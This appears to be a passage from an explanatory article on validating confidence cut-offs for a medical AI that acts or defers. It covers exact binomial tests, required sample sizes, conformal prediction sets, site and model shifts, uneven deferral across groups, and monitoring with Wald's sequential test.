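The calculation doesn't treat scores as probabilities, so they don't have to be calibrated. A threshold of 0.90 could pass whether the system's answers at that level are right 70% or 99% of the time, as long as errors are rare enough among all the accepted cases. Points, votes and logit margins work equally well as scores. If the score doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the test is still valid, but the accepted cases are no more likely to be right than the rest, and usually no candidate threshold passes.

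A designer can therefore put thresholds and margins on the same list of candidate rules and approve those that pass. The hospital can then choose the approved rule with the highest coverage on its own patients, though this doesn't prove that one rule is better.

The guarantee holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the patients the system will serve, and one case's result doesn't change the probability of another's. Several visits by the same person can break the second condition, and *Safe to Stop?* kept only one visit per patient. The designer must also not have used the test cases' answers to adjust the system or choose the candidates; otherwise, the p-values will be too favourable.

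The hospital should fix the number of cases beforehand as well. If it adds more cases and tests again after a cut-off narrowly fails, an unsafe cut-off gets another chance to pass.

### How many cases it takes

If the system makes no errors on M accepted cases, the p-value for an error limit of α is (1 − α)^M. For a limit of 5%, this is 0.051 with 58 cases and 0.048 with 59, so a hospital needs 59 error-free cases to support an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299, and each error raises the number of cases required.

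| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed for a 5% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

These figures count only the cases the system acts on, so at 50% coverage, 59 accepted cases require about 118 patients. They also apply only when a single candidate cut-off is tested. With the Bonferroni correction, testing five candidates raises the number of error-free cases needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 90, and testing 1,001 raises it to 194.

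A hospital that tests only the minimum of 59 accepted cases will often reject a good system. If the true selective error is 2.5%, half the limit, the chance of no errors in those cases is only 22%. The hospital needs about 400 accepted cases to have about an 80% chance of approving that system. If the true error is 4%, it needs about 2,700, because the test has to distinguish 4% from 5%.

### Conformal sets

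Conformal prediction takes a different approach and returns a set of answers instead of one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard version. Suppose a hospital wants the set to include the true disease for 90% of patients and has 500 fresh cases:

1. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability the system gave to the true disease.
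2. Sort these 500 scores and take the 451st smallest. The position is 501 × 0.9, rounded up.
3. If that score is 0.80, include every disease with a probability of at least 0.20 in a new patient's set.

The method works because a new patient's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of the old patients' scores. The set therefore includes the true disease with a probability between 90% and 90.2%, even if the system's probabilities are badly wrong. Such errors make the sets larger or less informative.

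A natural rule is to act when the set contains one answer and defer otherwise. Writing ℓ for the level in step 3, this means

act if p₁ ≥ ℓ and p₂ < ℓ

The rule uses both the top answer and the runner-up. With ℓ at 0.20, the system acts on patient B, whose top two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.14, and defers on patient A, whose top two are 0.55 and 0.40. Requiring a margin of 0.25 gives the same results. If the hospital accepts more sets that miss the true disease, ℓ rises. At 0.50, the system acts on A and defers on B, whose set is now empty. When ℓ is above one half, the runner-up can never reach it, so the rule becomes an ordinary threshold.

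Even when ℓ is low, this rule differs from a margin because the second-highest probability has to stay below a fixed limit rather than a fixed distance below the highest. With ℓ at 0.20, the system defers on a patient whose top two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.21, but acts on one with 0.21 and 0.19.

The score in step 1 can be any measure of how badly an answer fits the case, and the choice of score determines the resulting rule. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe adaptive prediction sets, which add answers from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a level q. Such a set has one answer exactly when p₁ ≥ q, so it gives an absolute threshold. To get a relative margin, a designer could score each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of the top probability to its own. The set would then have one answer exactly when the log-odds margin was larger than the cut-off. All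 three versions include the true answer equally often on average.

Several recent systems use the size of the set to decide when to defer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes one that accepts the answer if the set contains only one, and otherwise sends the case to one of several experts, using records of which answers each expert tends to confuse. Machcha and colleagues tested language models on medical exam questions, setting the level on 30% of the questions and aiming for 90% coverage on the rest. Models with larger sets tended to be less accurate and to abstain more, and the researchers concluded that set size could serve as a signal to abstain.

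### Why 90% coverage can mean 25% errors

Conformal coverage is the share of all prediction sets that include the true answer, not the share of cases on which a system acts. A coverage guarantee therefore doesn't limit the error rate among the sets with only one answer.

If the sets for a yes-or-no question omit the true answer for 10% of 1,000 patients, there are 100 misses. A set with both answers always includes the true one, so if 600 patients have such sets and the other 400 have single answers, all 100 misses are among those 400, and the selective error is 25%. If instead 50 sets are empty, 550 hold both answers and 400 hold one, the empty sets account for 50 of the misses, and the selective error is 50/400, or 12.5%.

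Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for two answers in *Classification with Reject Option*. They point out that earlier studies used several formulas for the error rate of single answers, and that none was fully correct for the setting where it appeared. The closest was approximately right when there were many calibration cases.

They also treat an empty set as a sign of an unfamiliar case and a double set as a sign of an ambiguous one. Whether this holds depends on the score. With softmax probabilities and a cut-off of 0.70, a patient with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets an empty set, even though the case is highly ambiguous.

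*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that produces more single-answer sets while keeping average coverage the same and sets small. This lets a system act more often, but average coverage doesn't control errors among the cases the system acts on. A hospital that wants that control can treat the single-answer rule as another candidate, freeze its level, and run the exact binomial test on cases it didn't use to set the level.

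### New sites and new models

A validated cut-off can fail at another hospital even if the system handles each kind of patient exactly as before. Suppose the system is wrong on 2% of the easy cases it accepts and 20% of the hard ones. If 10% of accepted cases are hard at the first hospital and 30% at the second, its selective error rises from 3.8% to 7.4%, so a cut-off that met a 5% limit at the first hospital exceeds that limit at the second. A change in how common the diseases are can have the same effect. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* lists this kind of loss in deployment separately from the statistical noise of a small sample. Testing more cases from the first hospital reduces the noise but not the loss caused by a different mix of patients.

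Model updates can change what a cut-off means. If an update doubles logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87 and the log-odds margin from 1 to 2. The system names the same disease on the same evidence, but it now passes a threshold of 0.80 or a margin of 1.5 that it failed before. A new prompt or a change in how a language model's answers are sampled can also alter the scores, so each counts as an update.

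### Uneven deferral between groups

A cut-off can meet its error limit across the whole population and still be unsafe for part of it. Suppose a system makes 29 errors in 1,000 accepted cases, which is strong evidence that its overall error rate is below a 5% limit. If one small group accounts for 50 of those cases and 10 of the errors, the error rate is 20% in that group and 2% in the others.

Raising the cut-off may not help, because deferring more cases can widen the gap in accuracy between groups, as Jones and colleagues showed in 2020. They tested classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

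As the classifiers deferred more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the group where it was lowest rose less and sometimes fell. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, more deferral lowered accuracy in the worst group.

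Deferring when confidence is low can reduce a classifier's accuracy in a group where it makes many confident errors. Suppose it is right about 40 patients in a group, 10 of them with high confidence, and wrong about 60, 40 of them with high confidence. If it acts only when its confidence is high, its accuracy falls from 40% on all 100 patients to 20% on the 50 it acts on. Jones and colleagues found that training the classifier to have similar accuracy in every group greatly reduced the problem, and deferral then helped every group. But this training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

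More recently, *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compared the logit margin with the top logit on two sets of photographs to test whether the choice of score matters. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds, and some birds appear against the wrong kind of background. NICO++ has 60 kinds of object in six settings. The table gives the results for OpenAI's CLIP, with cut-offs set to accept about 80% of images. The coverage gap is the overall coverage minus that of the group the system accepts least often.

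| Photographs | Score | Coverage gap | Error, worst group | Error, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Logit margin | 13.3 points | 28.1% | 9.8% |
| Waterbirds | Top logit | 4.2 points | 26.1% | 12.2% |
| NICO++ | Logit margin | 6.1 points | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| NICO++ | Top logit | 6.4 points | 16.7% | 10.9% |

On Waterbirds, using the top logit gave more even acceptance rates across groups but more errors overall. On NICO++, it gave more errors without making acceptance rates more even. Results for two other models were broadly similar, although on NICO++ their gaps between groups were somewhat smaller with the top logit.

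Changing the background of a Waterbirds image from land to water, or the reverse, changed the margin more than replacing it with another background of the same type. A large margin can therefore mean that the background matches the type of bird, rather than that the bird is easy to identify.

These results don't show that an absolute threshold on probability works better than a relative margin. Waterbirds images have only two possible answers, so top probability and margin rank them in the same order, and on NICO++ the two rankings were almost identical. The groups are backgrounds and settings, and Sahoo and colleagues warn against applying the findings to groups of people without a direct test.

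They also suggest a way to check whether a score is fairer. Adding random noise to a score makes acceptance more even across groups, because the decisions become more arbitrary. A fairer score should therefore do better than noise that achieves the same evenness. The top logit passed this check on Waterbirds but failed it for CLIP on NICO++.

Small groups face an extra difficulty because a model has less data about them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold defers most often on the smallest subgroups, and proposes using evidence from the broader groups they belong to before deferring. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferral can amplify existing disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* notes that an institution could also deliberately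 defer people it would rather not serve, using uncertainty as an excuse.

Deferral rates can be similar across some groups and differ across others, and a difference isn't always a fault. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether school students will answer a question correctly. When the models deferred about 20% of cases overall, they deferred 19–22% for each gender group, but 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. The paper attributes the difference between year groups to the difficulty of the older students' cases and doesn't consider it unfair, but says that a strict limit on deferral for each year group would require separate cut-offs.

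A hospital that wants a guarantee for a particular group has to test that group. If the group makes up 5% of accepted cases, the hospital needs about 1,180 accepted cases to expect 59 from the group. It must also count each group as another test when it corrects for multiple testing. *Safe to Stop?* recommends reporting groups with too few cases as unsupported rather than safe.

### What to log and when to retest

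For every patient, the hospital should record the system's version and settings, the evidence it had, all its scores, the cut-off, and whether it acted, asked or deferred. Keeping all the scores, including those for deferred patients, lets a designer test another threshold or margin on the same cases later. The record also needs the patient's site, which of the groups the hospital wants to monitor the patient belongs to, and the true diagnosis once it is known.

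Coverage is the easiest thing to monitor because it doesn't require true diagnoses. If a system that used to act on 68% of patients now acts on 50%, either the patients or the scores have changed. Rescoring the same saved cases every week helps to tell which, since a change in their scores points to the software. Steady coverage is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. In the pneumonia outbreak described earlier, the system would make more errors even though each patient's scores stayed the same.

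To monitor selective error, the hospital has to establish the true diagnosis for a random sample of the patients on whom the system acted. Counting only those who return because their treatment failed would miss other errors, so the error rate would be unreliable.

Repeating the exact binomial test after every review would cause the same problem as adding patients after a near miss. Wald's test, described earlier, avoids it. Suppose the limit is 5% and the hospital wants to know if the error rate has doubled to 10%. The hospital starts a ratio at 1, multiplies it by 0.10/0.05 = 2 for each error, and multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 for each correct answer. If the ratio reaches 20, the hospital stops the system from acting alone and investigates.

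As in the infection example, a cut-off of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Six errors in the first 25 reviewed cases would reach that cut-off. If the true error rate is 10%, the alarm goes off after an average of roughly 150 reviewed cases, and if it is 20%, after about 35.

An alarm is one reason to retest. A move to a new site, an update to the model or its prompts, and a change in which patients reach the system are others, and the hospital shouldn't wait for an alarm in those cases. Each retest needs a new plan and new cases. *Safe to Stop?* recommends a signed and dated record, made before anyone sees the new diagnoses, of:

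- which patients count and how doctors will confirm their diagnoses
- the model, its settings and the candidate cut-offs in their testing order
- the error and coverage limits, the sample size and the analysis code

If the designer changes any of these after seeing the results, the hospital can still use the analysis to plan another test, but it needs a new set of unused cases before it can approve the cut-off.
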